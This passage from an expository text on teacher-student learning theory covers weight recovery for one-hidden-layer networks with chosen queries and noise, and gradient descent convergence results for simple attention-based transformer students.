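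Rotating images, flipping them or adding noise with mean zero did not solve the problem. The average distance fell to 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ when the added noise was positive at every pixel of one copy of an image and negative at every pixel of another. Beiser and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the queries vary a hidden neuron's input. Noise with mean zero largely cancels across the 784 pixels, so it rarely moves the neuron between its inactive and active ranges, while noise with a consistent sign changes the input much more.

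With 5,000 images as queries and no augmentation, gradient descent recovered teachers of up to 32 neurons. Adding one-sided noise and new images stitched from nine patches extended this to 512 neurons, a teacher with about 80 times as many parameters as there were images. Gradient descent can thus recover a network's weights in practice, at least when the network has one hidden layer and the queries can be chosen freely.

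### Transformer students

The proofs for transformers cover much simpler models. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn*, studied a one-layer student whose attention depends only on the positions of its input vectors, called tokens. At each output position, the teacher averages K of the D tokens, multiplies the result by a matrix V*, and may apply ReLU. Convolutional layers with average pooling have this form.

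Gradient descent on the population loss provably recovers V* and the attention weights when all trainable weights start at zero, the tokens are normal and the number of tokens, D, is large enough. The excess loss after T steps is of order 1/T, with a matching lower bound. Doubling D multiplies the upper bound on the number of steps needed by about 90, after accounting for the smaller learning rate that the theorem requires.

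The slow rate comes from the softmax function, which turns scores into attention weights and never gives a token exactly zero weight. If the right tokens score higher than the wrong ones by a, each wrong token gets a weight proportional to e^(−a), and the excess loss is proportional to e^(−2a). Under gradient flow, a then grows at a rate proportional to e^(−2a), so e^(2a) grows linearly with time t and the excess loss falls like 1/t. The teacher's attention weights correspond to an infinite a, so no finite parameter matches the teacher. There is therefore no ball around a true parameter in which the loss could be convex, but gradient descent still converges to the teacher's function.

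Zhang and colleagues also trained the student to imitate the first layer of an image classifier on MNIST. The cosine similarity between the student's matrix and the teacher's rose above 0.9. The student did not learn the attention weights for patches at the edge of the image, which are nearly blank and so carry little information.

Attention that depends on the content of the tokens is harder to analyse. Xu, Sagitova and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models*, asked when online SGD escapes a start that contains no information about the teacher. The unknown is a d × d attention matrix S, and the answer depends on how the student represents it:

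- If the student trains S directly, it can remain at an uninformative point.
- If S = WWᵀ and the student trains W, it reaches a clear overlap with the teacher after about d² log d samples, under mild conditions. A matrix of this form always has a positive trace. Student and teacher therefore share a component along the identity matrix, which correlates their outputs from the start.
- If S = UVᵀ and the student trains U and V, the average attention score adjusts first. Whether the student then learns within about d² log d samples depends on whether this adjustment breaks the symmetry of the starting point.

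Training S as a single matrix is one way to restore local convexity, but Xu and colleagues' result shows that it can also prevent SGD from leaving its starting point. As with extra neurons, a representation with simpler geometry near the true parameter can be harder to train from a random start.

Overlap with the teacher is only the first stage of recovery. For the tied form WWᵀ, Xu and colleagues also give a rate for full recovery, but they assume a Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition.
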